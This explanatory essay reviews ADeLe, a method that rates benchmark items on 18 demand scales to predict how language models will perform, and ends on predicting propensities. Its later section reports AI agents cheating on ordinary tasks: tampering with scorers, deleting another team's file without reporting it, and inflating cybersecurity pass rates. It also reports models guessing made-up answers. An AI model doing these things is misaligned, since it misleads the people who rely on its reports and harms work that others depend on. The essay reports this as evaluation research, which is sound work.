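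| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences (including law and business); everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unusual the item is); volume (how long it takes a competent person) |

Each scale has a rubric that defines the demand, describes every level from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high) and gives three examples of each. For knowledge, the levels run roughly from elementary school to graduate study. Zhou and colleagues suggest that one well-known puzzle could be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. In the puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look.

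By these rubrics, a salary-only tax return might need level 2 knowledge of applied sciences and level 1 quantitative reasoning. A farm return might need level 4 knowledge and score much higher on volume, but need little more quantitative reasoning. An extra measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 items. For each scale, it received the rubric and the item, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5, producing 289,944 ratings in total. People usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so they would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours for the whole set.

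To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, 50 for each scale. Three people rated each item, and they discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two or more levels. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random ratings would produce. Agreement was lowest for applied sciences, at 0.75, which is still above the 0.7 that researchers usually regard as good.

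This is less precise than it sounds. By the usual formula, two raters who were always one level apart would score about 0.83. Some disagreements were also much larger. On a question about the results of fertilisation, the human raters gave applied sciences a 0 and GPT-4o gave it a 4. The rubrics put medicine under applied sciences and biology under natural sciences, so the boundary is easy to misjudge. Raters who hadn't worked on the project might disagree more often.

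### From ratings to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on all the items. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, they used only items on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge. Otherwise, difficult algebra in a physics problem could lower a model's score for natural science.

They then calculated the model's success rate at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, this was 4.3, so the model should get more than half of such items right at level 3. Repeating this for every scale gives an ability profile.

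Unlike a standard item response estimate, this number doesn't change when somebody adds another model to the study. It can still depend on the choice of items, because a level 4 physics problem may also need level 4 logic. Two pairs of scales, both involving learning and abstraction, had correlations above 0.8.

The profiles show that larger models score higher mainly on knowledge. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and modelling other minds, although the last result comes from only about 300 items.

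### A worked prediction

Zhou and colleagues give an example with four scales. A model with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) attempts an item with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the model will fail, because its second ability is two levels below the demand.

In the *Nature* supplement, they also turn such comparisons into probabilities. They subtract each demand d from the matching ability a and use the item response formula with a discrimination of 1:

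chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Difference | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

The arithmetic mean of the four chances is 67%. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product, is 52%. It is lower because a very small number lowers a product more than it lowers a sum.

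If a model falls far short of what a task requires on one scale, that shortfall should usually dominate the forecast, because strengths elsewhere can't make up for it. A model that doesn't know how farmers must value their livestock will get a farmer's tax return wrong, however well it reads the client's letter. An average across scales works better when one ability can substitute for another, as when someone with poor eyesight recognises a friend by voice.

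By this reasoning, even the geometric mean is too high, and the overestimate grows with the number of scales. If a model is two levels short on one of 18 scales and two levels above the demand on the other 17, the geometric mean is 79% and the arithmetic mean is 84%. Multiplying all the chances together would give too low a forecast, only 10% for a model two levels above the demand on all 18 scales. Using the lowest chance would give 12% in both examples with a shortfall.

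Zhou and colleagues tested several ways of combining the chances for each scale on the real data, with an extra term for guessing. The geometric mean had an AUROC of 0.738 and the arithmetic mean 0.741. A compromise between them did best, at 0.757. This gives little support to the idea that a shortfall on one scale should dominate, but another flaw in the formula may have hidden the effect. In the example, the first scale gives a chance of only 73%, even though the item demands nothing on that scale.

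### What the benchmarks turned out to demand

A researcher can also use the ratings to find out what a benchmark requires before running any models on it. Zhou and colleagues rated items from 20 benchmarks and found that some covered too narrow a range of the demand they were supposed to measure (low sensitivity), while others also made substantial demands they were not meant to measure (low specificity).

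TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA are supposed to test reasoning about time, but their items cover a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't show how a model's success changes as such problems get harder. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on almost every other scale, so a model could fail the questions for many reasons besides bad logic.

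The *Nature* supplement extends the audit to other benchmarks that people cite as evidence for or against reasoning in language models.

| Benchmark | Typical reasoning demand | Other important demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | About level 1 | Few |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | Low | Elementary knowledge |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | Levels 2 to 3 | Knowledge of mathematics |
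| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | About level 3 | Advanced scientific knowledge |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | Levels 4 to 5 | Knowledge of mathematics, long proofs |

The differences help explain why researchers disagree about whether models can reason. Some cite near-perfect scores on GSM8K as evidence that they can, while others cite low scores on USAMO 2025 as evidence that they can't. A model that reasons well up to about level 3 or 4 would be expected to produce both results. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 62% of the easy problems in OlymMATH, another olympiad-style benchmark, but only 13% of the hard ones. The hard set contains more problems that require level 4 reasoning, which is close to the model's limit, where its success rate falls fastest.

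A harder benchmark doesn't always require more reasoning. GPQA Diamond is a harder subset of GPQA, but it requires slightly less reasoning than the full set. The extra difficulty comes mostly from specialist knowledge. This supports Salaudeen and colleagues' doubt that GPQA separates reasoning from specialist knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues apply the same argument to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper about puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The paper found that reasoning models failed once the puzzles got large enough, and concluded that they weren't really reasoning. Larger puzzles mainly get a higher ADeLe rating for volume, while their rating for reasoning demand stays between about 2 and 4.

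That conclusion depends on the definition of reasoning. Someone who thinks reasoning includes carrying out a long plan without a mistake could accept all the ratings and still call this a failure of reasoning. The rubrics clarify the disagreement, but they can't establish which definition is better.

### Predicting new tasks and new benchmarks

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues replaced the simple formula with a trained assessor for each of the 15 models. Each assessor takes an item's 18 ratings and its unguessability as inputs. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree might first split items by whether their logical demand is above 3, and then by whether their volume is above 2. The assessor can therefore learn from the data when one high demand is enough to cause failure.

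They compared it with two black-box assessors that use the question's text. One is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to predict success. The other is a random forest that uses the average of the words' embeddings (numerical representations).

The researchers tested each assessor in three ways. In the first test they hid random items, so the assessor had seen others from the same task. They hid whole tasks in the second, out of 63 in total, and whole benchmarks in the third. The table gives the preprint's averages, in which models with higher success rates count for more. Calibration errors are in brackets.

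| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

The *Nature* figures for the demand ratings differ from these by no more than 0.002.

The ratings and the fine-tuned model ranked items equally well on familiar tasks, where a black-box model has plenty of similar results to learn from. The ratings were slightly better on new tasks and clearly better on new benchmarks.

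The difference in calibration is larger. On new benchmarks, forecasts from the ratings were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Calibration matters, for example, to an accountant who uses such forecasts to decide which returns to check by hand.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for a general audience, reports that forecasts were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This may be a loose description of AUROC, which is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. The two models' AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks.

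The averages may also overstate how well all the assessors predict success, because pooling easy and hard benchmarks can raise the AUROC. Calibration errors can also cancel out if forecasts are too high for one benchmark and too low for another. Someone who needs predictions for only one kind of task, such as an accountant who only prepares tax returns, would learn more from the AUROC and calibration error within each benchmark.

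### Did the rubrics or GPT-4o make the difference?

GPT-4o is a much stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B, so the ratings might have predicted better because GPT-4o understood the questions better, not because the rubrics defined useful constructs.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with two other models. With DeepSeek-V3, another strong model, the results were almost the same as with GPT-4o. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, the AUROC fell to 0.80 on familiar tasks, 0.76 on new tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks. The fine-tuned Llama of the same size scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.69 on the same three.

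When the two approaches use models of the same size, the rubrics rank items worse on familiar and new tasks, and only slightly better on new benchmarks. Much of the rubrics' advantage in ranking seems to come from a strong rater. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a model as strong as GPT-4o on the text.

The advantage in calibration is more robust. Even with the small Llama as rater, the calibration error on new benchmarks was 0.04, a third of the fine-tuned model's. The random forest alone can't explain this, because the assessor based on word embeddings was also a random forest and had an error of 0.11. This is the best evidence in the study that the ratings carry over to unfamiliar tasks better than patterns in the text do.

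GPT-4o, which supplied the ratings, was also one of the 15 models in the study, and the assessors predicted its results more accurately than any other model's. It was still the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3 or Llama supplied the ratings, which suggests that the accuracy wasn't due to GPT-4o's ratings reflecting its own weaknesses.

### Reasoning models

All 15 models date from January 2025 or earlier, and only six are reasoning models (two from OpenAI and four from DeepSeek). The results for these six matter most because today's leading models are reasoning models. The table shows simple averages of Zhou and colleagues' AUROCs for new benchmarks.

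| Models | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nine other models | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Six reasoning models | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The ratings had a large advantage for the older kind of model but almost none for reasoning models. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the scores were 0.710 and 0.704. The ratings were still much better calibrated for all six models, with an average error of 0.03 compared with 0.12.

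Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy mainly to gaps in the data, including a shortage of very hard items. If a model gets almost everything right, there are few failures to learn from. This is plausible for o1, which got 84% of the items right. But a shortage of failures can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest DeepSeek model got only 35% right and its AUROC on new benchmarks was also just 0.71. A Llama model with a similar success rate, 38%, had an AUROC of 0.78.

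Chance doesn't explain the drop either. The researchers ran the reasoning models with settings that make their answers vary more between attempts, but that would also have made them harder to predict on familiar tasks, where they were about as predictable as the other models. More likely, the link between demands and success changes from one benchmark to another in a way that the scales don't capture. The researchers could test this by rating more benchmarks and running several current reasoning models on them.

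### Hard items and real work

The shortage of hard items also affects the ability profiles. According to the curves in the supplement, the highest level had 1,390 items suitable for measuring knowledge of applied sciences, 13 for modelling other minds and one for verbal expression.

The best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so their curves may not fall to 50% until beyond the end of the scale. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that success falls to zero at level 20. An ability of 7 is therefore an extrapolation, and testing the model on harder items could change it considerably. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the 5+ items into levels 5 to 10.

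The items are also more clear-cut than most office work. Zhou and colleagues excluded benchmarks with long answers or several valid ones because these are hard to mark automatically. They also removed 27% of their initial 21,996 items, mostly because GPT-4o flagged the question or its answer key as faulty, or because two language models disagreed on how to mark the answers. This was sensible for building a reliable test, but an accountant's clients also send ambiguous questions, and the study can't show how well the ratings would predict a model's responses to those.

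Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their set of items contains few agent-like tasks. Almost all the items ask for one answer to a written question. An AI assistant that completes a tax return may search a folder, use a calculator, notice a missing receipt and email the client. Its success depends partly on its tools and on whether it recovers from mistakes. Raters could apply the existing scales to such a job, but these results don't show whether the forecasts would be accurate. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to add new scales, including scales for propensities.

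### Matching the levels to the world's population

The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, each step up should reduce the number of people who could answer an item to about a tenth. Zhou and colleagues used this rule when they wrote the rubrics, but did not calibrate it against the world's population. Level 4 logic might therefore be much more common among people than level 4 knowledge of law.

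Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, set out to correct this. They define an item's level as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population who would answer correctly and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, one person in 1,000 can answer a level 3 item. With a base of 4, one person in 64 can. Romero and colleagues estimate a separate base for each scale, so that they can convert all the scales to a common one.

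The researchers started with test questions with known success rates, including some from PISA and TIMSS, two international school assessments. Pupils who take school tests aren't typical of the world's population, since many adults have forgotten their algebra and some never learned any. The researchers therefore gave a language model each question, the pupils' success rate, and descriptions of the pupils and of the world's population, and asked it to estimate the success rate for the world.

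The researchers checked the method by using one subgroup's results to predict those of everyone who took the test. They report that the best prompts produced low errors and mostly kept the questions in the right order of difficulty. On the recalibrated scales, current AI models were further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

The check is much easier than the real task, which is to estimate the success rate of the world's eight billion people from a group of pupils, because in the check the subgroup and the full sample sat the same test. Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population to see whether the estimates are right.

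Recalibration would make very little difference to the trained assessors. A new base stretches or shrinks a whole scale without changing the order of the items, so a decision tree can move its thresholds to match. But recalibration would affect the simple formula. If the second scale in the worked example stretched by half, the model's ability would rise from 2 to 3 and the demand from 4 to 6. The shortfall would grow from two levels to three, and the chance of success on that scale would fall from 12% to 5%.

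## What is lost when a taxonomy is shortened or replaced?

Rating every item on 18 scales takes a lot of work, and some of it may be unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues retrained their assessors on shorter lists of ratings. They also tried replacing the scales with other taxonomies, or with a single rating of each item's difficulty. The shorter lists lost little accuracy, especially on new benchmarks, but most of the replacements were much less accurate.

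### From 19 inputs to six

The full assessor has 19 inputs: the 18 demand ratings and unguessability. Zhou and colleagues made an 11-input version by merging related scales and using the highest rating in each group. The five knowledge scales became one, so a farm tax return that needs level 4 knowledge of applied sciences and level 2 knowledge of mathematics would get a 4 for knowledge.

For a six-input version, they kept unguessability and five scales: knowing what one knows, knowledge of formal sciences, learning and abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. They also tested the three inputs that aren't capabilities (atypicality, volume and unguessability) and the other 16 separately.

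The table shows AUROC, with calibration errors in brackets. Models with higher success rates count for more in these averages.

| Inputs | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| 11 broad inputs | 0.825 (0.011) | 0.797 (0.026) | 0.745 (0.042) |
| Six selected inputs | 0.811 (0.012) | 0.784 (0.031) | 0.742 (0.056) |
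| 16, without the three non-capabilities | 0.827 (0.010) | 0.798 (0.022) | 0.731 (0.042) |
| The three non-capabilities only | 0.742 (0.006) | 0.701 (0.045) | 0.644 (0.089) |

Cutting the list from 19 inputs to six lowered the AUROC by 0.028 on familiar tasks but by only 0.005 on new benchmarks. When Zhou and colleagues kept all 19 inputs but used ratings from DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o, the AUROC on new benchmarks changed by more, 0.008. With only 20 benchmarks, a difference of 0.005 could easily be due to chance.

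The extra scales may help less on new benchmarks because an assessor can use them to learn the peculiarities of the benchmarks it was trained on.

Shortening the list worsened calibration more than ranking. On new benchmarks, calibration error rose by half, from 0.037 to 0.056. For o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the AUROC improved as the list got shorter, from 0.710 with 19 inputs to 0.725 with 11 and 0.737 with six, while calibration error rose from 0.015 to 0.039 and then 0.043. An accountant who only needs to rank returns by risk could use the short list, but one who relies on the probabilities would be better off with the full list.

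### How the choice of scales flatters the short list

Zhou and colleagues ranked the inputs by importance and kept the top six. To measure an input's importance, they shuffled its values among the items, measured how much worse the assessor's predictions became, and averaged the results across all 15 models. The data included the benchmarks that they later hid to test the short list, so those benchmarks had already influenced which inputs were on it. A fairer test would choose the six again each time benchmarks were hidden, using only the benchmarks that remained.

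In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues also tested randomly chosen lists of inputs, ten at each length. Each extra input helped less than the one before, but short random lists predicted noticeably worse than the full set. When they added the most important inputs first, accuracy stopped improving after about eight, particularly on new tasks and benchmarks. They suggest that the assessors may have been overfitting, and that different benchmarks may need different scales.

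Different models may need different scales too. Logical reasoning was the second most important input for predicting Meta's Llama models, the fifth for OpenAI's, and outside the top ten for DeepSeek's. Knowledge of natural science was fourth for DeepSeek's models and outside the top ten for the other two families. The DeepSeek models in the study are small and trained to reason, so they may fail more often from missing knowledge than from faulty logic. A researcher who had shortened the list using only Llama models might have dropped the natural science scale, which matters for DeepSeek's reasoning models.

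A scale can also look unimportant because the benchmarks rarely require the ability it measures. Zhou and colleagues examined each scale separately, using only items on which no other demand was higher. Higher demand went with lower success on 17 of the 18 scales, and the correlation was stronger than −0.25 on 14 of them. The other four were spatial reasoning, modelling other minds, everyday knowledge, and knowledge of social sciences and humanities. All four are among the scales with the most ratings of zero, so Zhou and colleagues advise against removing them. Modelling other minds might matter a good deal to an accountant who uses an AI to answer upset clients.

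Longer taxonomies have uses besides prediction. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) divides language model capabilities into 91 subskills and uses them to check what existing evaluations cover. A broad domain can look well covered even when most studies in it test the same subskill. Merging the 91 subskills into their domains would hide which ones get little testing, even if it raised the AUROC.

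### How much of the accuracy comes from capabilities?

Atypicality, volume and unguessability reached an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks without information about the abilities or knowledge an item requires. This is plausibly because a model is more likely to have seen a common question during training, a long problem offers more chances to make a mistake, and a question with four options is easier to guess than one with none.

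But much of this information is also in the other ratings, since long problems often require more reasoning. On new benchmarks, adding the three inputs to the other 16 raised the AUROC by only 0.016, from 0.731 to 0.747. Adding the 16 to the three raised it by 0.103. The capability ratings therefore give the assessor much more unique information than the three inputs do.

The three inputs may be even less useful for accounting work. Preparing a tax return doesn't involve choosing among four answers, so unguessability would be about the same for every return and couldn't help to rank them. Unguessability was the most important input for Llama models and the second most important for the other two families, so some of the accuracy in the benchmark results probably wouldn't carry over.

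### Bloom's levels, task categories and general difficulty

The supplement compares ADeLe with three other ways of describing an item, all rated by GPT-4o:

- **Bloom's taxonomy**, which teachers use to classify learning goals, gives each item one of six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis or evaluation.
- **Miller and Tang's taxonomy** has six categories of work that people give to generative AI: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating content and retrieving information. GPT-4o answered yes or no for each.
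- **General difficulty** is a single rating from 1 to 5. In one version, GPT-4o simply received the question "How difficult do you think this question (task instance) is", with the scale. In the other, it received a rubric describing each level.

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on each set of ratings, and on two combinations.

| Ratings | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
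| Bloom | 0.659 (0.002) | 0.618 (0.052) | 0.582 (0.095) |
| Miller and Tang | 0.659 (0.003) | 0.594 (0.050) | 0.558 (0.089) |
| General difficulty, bare question | 0.729 (0.001) | 0.704 (0.043) | 0.699 (0.090) |
| General difficulty, with rubric | 0.704 (0.001) | 0.667 (0.039) | 0.660 (0.082) |
| Bloom and bare question | 0.765 (0.004) | 0.748 (0.036) | 0.706 (0.066) |
| Miller and Tang and bare question | 0.757 (0.005) | 0.723 (0.049) | 0.711 (0.061) |

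The supplement's captions for new tasks and new benchmarks appear to be swapped, because the ADeLe score quoted in each caption matches the result for the other. The table above labels the results according to those scores.

Bloom's levels describe the kind of thinking an item requires, not how hard it is. Recalling an obscure clause of tax law is level 1 and judging whether an advertisement is worth its cost is level 6, but a model may well do better on the second. Miller and Tang's categories don't separate easy items from hard ones at all. A salary-only tax return and a farm return would probably get the same answer for each of the six categories.

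The bare question did surprisingly well. On new benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.699, slightly higher than the 0.692 of the Llama model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on the full text of the items. For the six reasoning models, it averaged 0.687, compared with 0.702 for all 19 ADeLe inputs, and it ranked items slightly better than ADeLe for the two largest DeepSeek models. For the nine other models, ADeLe did much better, with 0.768 compared with 0.685 for the bare question.

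For the six reasoning models, the kind people mostly use now, 18 detailed ratings ranked unfamiliar items only slightly better than one rough impression of difficulty. But the detailed ratings were much better calibrated, with an average error of 0.03 compared with 0.08.

ADeLe may have had an unfair advantage in this comparison. Its assessor was given information about how easy each item was to guess, and the supplement doesn't mention giving that information to the alternatives. Without atypicality, volume and unguessability, ADeLe's AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.731, only 0.020 ahead of Miller and Tang's categories combined with the question itself. The same gap was 0.070 on familiar tasks.

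### Number, content and graded levels

ADeLe differs from the alternatives in how many ratings it uses, what the ratings are about and whether they have levels. Most of the comparisons change at least two of these at once, so they don't isolate the effect of a taxonomy's length.

Merging 19 inputs into 11 is the best test of how the number of inputs alone affects prediction, because the merged inputs cover the same subjects and keep their levels. Removing 13 inputs outright also changes the content. After the merge, predictions were worse by 0.014 on familiar tasks and by 0.002 on new benchmarks.

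Miller and Tang's taxonomy and the short version of ADeLe both have six inputs, but their AUROCs on new benchmarks were 0.558 and 0.742 respectively. The number of inputs can't explain this gap. The content of the inputs might, since "summarising" and "logical reasoning" are different sorts of category. The levels might too, since ADeLe's scales run from 0 to 5 while Miller and Tang's categories allow only yes or no. The short version of ADeLe also benefited from having its six inputs chosen with hindsight.

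Researchers could separate the effect of content from the effect of levels by converting ADeLe's existing ratings to yes or no, for example by counting level 3 and above as yes, and retraining the assessors. If the AUROC fell most of the way to 0.558, the levels would explain most of the gap. This would take very little compute, since one model's assessor trains in about four seconds on a laptop.

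On new benchmarks, replacing the random forest with logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the effects of the demands, lowered the AUROC more than removing 13 of the 19 inputs did. With all 19 inputs, the AUROC fell from 0.747 to 0.710. The loss was small for GPT-4o, from 0.826 to 0.814, but for o1 the AUROC fell from 0.710 to 0.607.

### A longer definition that predicted worse

None of these cuts and replacements tests whether better definitions improve prediction. The closest comparison is between the two versions of general difficulty. In both, GPT-4o gave each item one rating on the same five levels, and the main difference was whether it received a written definition. The definition made the ranking worse, lowering the AUROC by 0.025 on familiar tasks, 0.037 on new tasks and 0.039 on new benchmarks. The AUROC fell for all 15 models in all three tests. Calibration hardly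 changed.

The bare question's advantage was smaller than average in predicting GPT-4o's own results, at 0.015 on familiar tasks and 0.022 on new benchmarks. This suggests that the advantage didn't come from GPT-4o drawing on information about which tasks are hard for it, because the advantage should then have been largest for GPT-4o's own results.

More likely, the rubric wasn't very good for this purpose. The rater has to combine 12 kinds of demand, from attention to knowledge of everyday life, into one number. The rubric's top level mentions exceptional attention, expert knowledge, sophisticated social cognition and complex spatial reasoning, among other things. An extremely hard algebra problem needs only some of these, so a rater who followed the wording closely might give it too low a score. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026)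 calls prompts that apply all the criteria at once "holistic" and those that take each criterion separately "analytic". It treats the number of things a rater must consider together as one source of difficulty. ADeLe's 18 separate rubrics are analytic, so the failure of this holistic rubric is little evidence about them.

It shows that a longer definition can make predictions worse. General difficulty is still a vague construct even when its definition is half a page long.

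### The missing experiment

The results on new benchmarks can be arranged by the number of inputs and the amount of definition.

| Inputs | Name or bare question | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| General difficulty | 0.699 | 0.660 |
| Six selected ADeLe inputs | Not tested | 0.742 |
| All 19 ADeLe inputs | Not tested | 0.747 |

To test whether the definitions improve prediction, researchers would have GPT-4o score the same items again, given only the name of each scale and the numbers 0 to 5. Unguessability would stay the same in both versions, since it mostly comes from counting the answer options. If the full rubrics predicted better than the names alone, the difference would be due to the definitions. If the two did equally well, what GPT-4o already associates with a name like "logical reasoning" would be enough for prediction, though people might still need the rubrics to understand the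 results.

The test would also need to control for prompt length, because a long prompt may make a rater more careful whatever it contains. A third version could use rubrics as long and detailed as ADeLe's but describing features that shouldn't affect success. Each version should keep the instruction to reason step by step, so that only the definition changes.

It would be sensible to check first that the wording of a definition changes the ratings, because if vague and careful definitions of logical reasoning produced the same ratings, they would also produce the same predictions. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a language model compared pairs of business models. The results were almost identical whether the prompt asked which was more likely to succeed or which was the better idea, but they shifted by 12 to 13 points when it asked which was better written.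 The raters seem consistent enough for such a check. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's new ratings agreed with its old ones at 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

Language models appear to use the rubrics they receive. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), 12 language models judged the difficulty of medical exam questions with and without a rubric that sorted difficulty into bands. They mentioned such bands in at most 0.7% of their explanations without the rubric, but 11 of the 12 mentioned them in at least 82% with it. Some of the rubrics also specified what not to count, such as the amount of laboratory data in a question, and such instructions could improve difficulty ratings.

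Researchers should test the predictions on whole benchmarks that the assessor hasn't seen, report results for each benchmark separately, and include current reasoning models.

The number of benchmarks matters more than the number of items. Suppose the advantage of careful definitions varies from one benchmark to another with a standard deviation of 0.05 in AUROC. With 20 benchmarks, the average advantage would be uncertain by about 0.02 either way, so researchers could easily miss a real gain of 0.01. They would need about 100 benchmarks to reduce the uncertainty to 0.01.

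A first attempt could be much smaller. Zhou and colleagues have answers from 15 models and a reduced set of 6,179 items that gives ability profiles similar to those from the full 16,108. Rating the reduced set again on 18 scales, using only the scales' names, would take about 111,000 ratings. That could reveal a large effect of definitions on the older models before new ones are tested.

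## Can the same approach predict what a model tends to do?

A capability score can show that a model is able to complete a tax return, but not whether it will agree with a client who is plainly wrong. That depends on the model's propensities, or what it tends to do in given circumstances. If more capable models always behaved better, an evaluator could predict behaviour from capability alone.

### Does behaviour follow capability?

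*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety benchmarks largely measured capability. The researchers gave each model a capability score, the first principal component of its results on standard benchmarks, and compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The capability scores correlated strongly with results on many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

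Newer results suggest that some kinds of behaviour are much less tied to capability. Ai2's BenchMIRT found a safety dimension separate from reasoning. A clearer example comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated.

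Cheating here includes an agent tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table lists some of them beside scores on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark results from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

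| Model | Version of the index | Capability score | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Current | 62 | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Current | 59 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Current | 57 | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Older | 63 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Older | 59 | 62.8% |

The current scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Claude Opus 5 score is from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), and the Gemini 3.8 Flash score is from a September post by Artificial Analysis (2026). Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable.

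Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were only four points apart on the older index, but Gemini cheated more than four times as often. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the current index, cheated about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second. That difference is smaller in percentage points and less certain: Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same rate as Fable 5.2.

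Capability has some bearing on cheating, since the models that cheat least are mostly near the top of the index. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put the best open-weight model 12 points behind the leader in October. But the developer's name would be a better guide than the score. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google's Gemini 4 models, one of which scored 60 on the current index, cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs.

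The ranking doesn't measure honesty as a whole. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, but Artificial Analysis found that it guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. An accountant who chose it for its low cheating rate might still get made-up tax rules. "Honesty" may be another jingle, one name for several constructs. "Safety" has the same problem, because Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in documents or web pages.

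Cheating can also make capability scores too high. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models' average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating raised some models' pass rates as much as fivefold. The raw scores would therefore overestimate how often models succeed at work where there are no answers to steal.

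### The ideal band

In the usual item response formula, the chance of success only rises with ability. Propensities often work differently, because either too much or too little can lead to a worse result. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A model that is too cautious will take the $10, and a reckless one will gamble on the $500.

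The researchers, several of whom also worked on ADeLe, therefore give each item an ideal band instead of a single difficulty. For risk aversion, the scale runs from −3 (strongly prefers risk) to 3 (strongly avoids it), and the band for this item is −3 to 1. The formula is

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Here θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, and r is half its width. The first term falls when the model has too little of the propensity and the second when it has too much. Dividing by σ(a′r)² sets the chance of success to exactly 1 in the middle of the band.

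The slope, a′, equals a + exp(1/r) − 1, so it is steeper for narrow bands. When a = 1, this adjustment always keeps the chance of success at the edges between 50% and 57%. Without it, a model at the edge of a narrow band would be almost as likely to succeed as one in the middle.

Without special instructions, GPT-4o had a measured risk aversion of −1.34. The band is four units wide, so r is 2. If a is 1, a′ is exp(0.5), or 1.65. GPT-4o is 1.66 above the lower limit and 2.34 below the upper one, so the two terms are σ(1.65 × 1.66) = 0.939 and σ(1.65 × 2.34) = 0.979. Dividing their product, 0.920, by σ(3.30)², which is 0.930, gives a 99% chance of choosing correctly.

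The same calculation for three other models gives very different results.

| Model | Measured risk aversion | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | −2.79 | 63% |
| GPT-4o | −1.34 | 99% |
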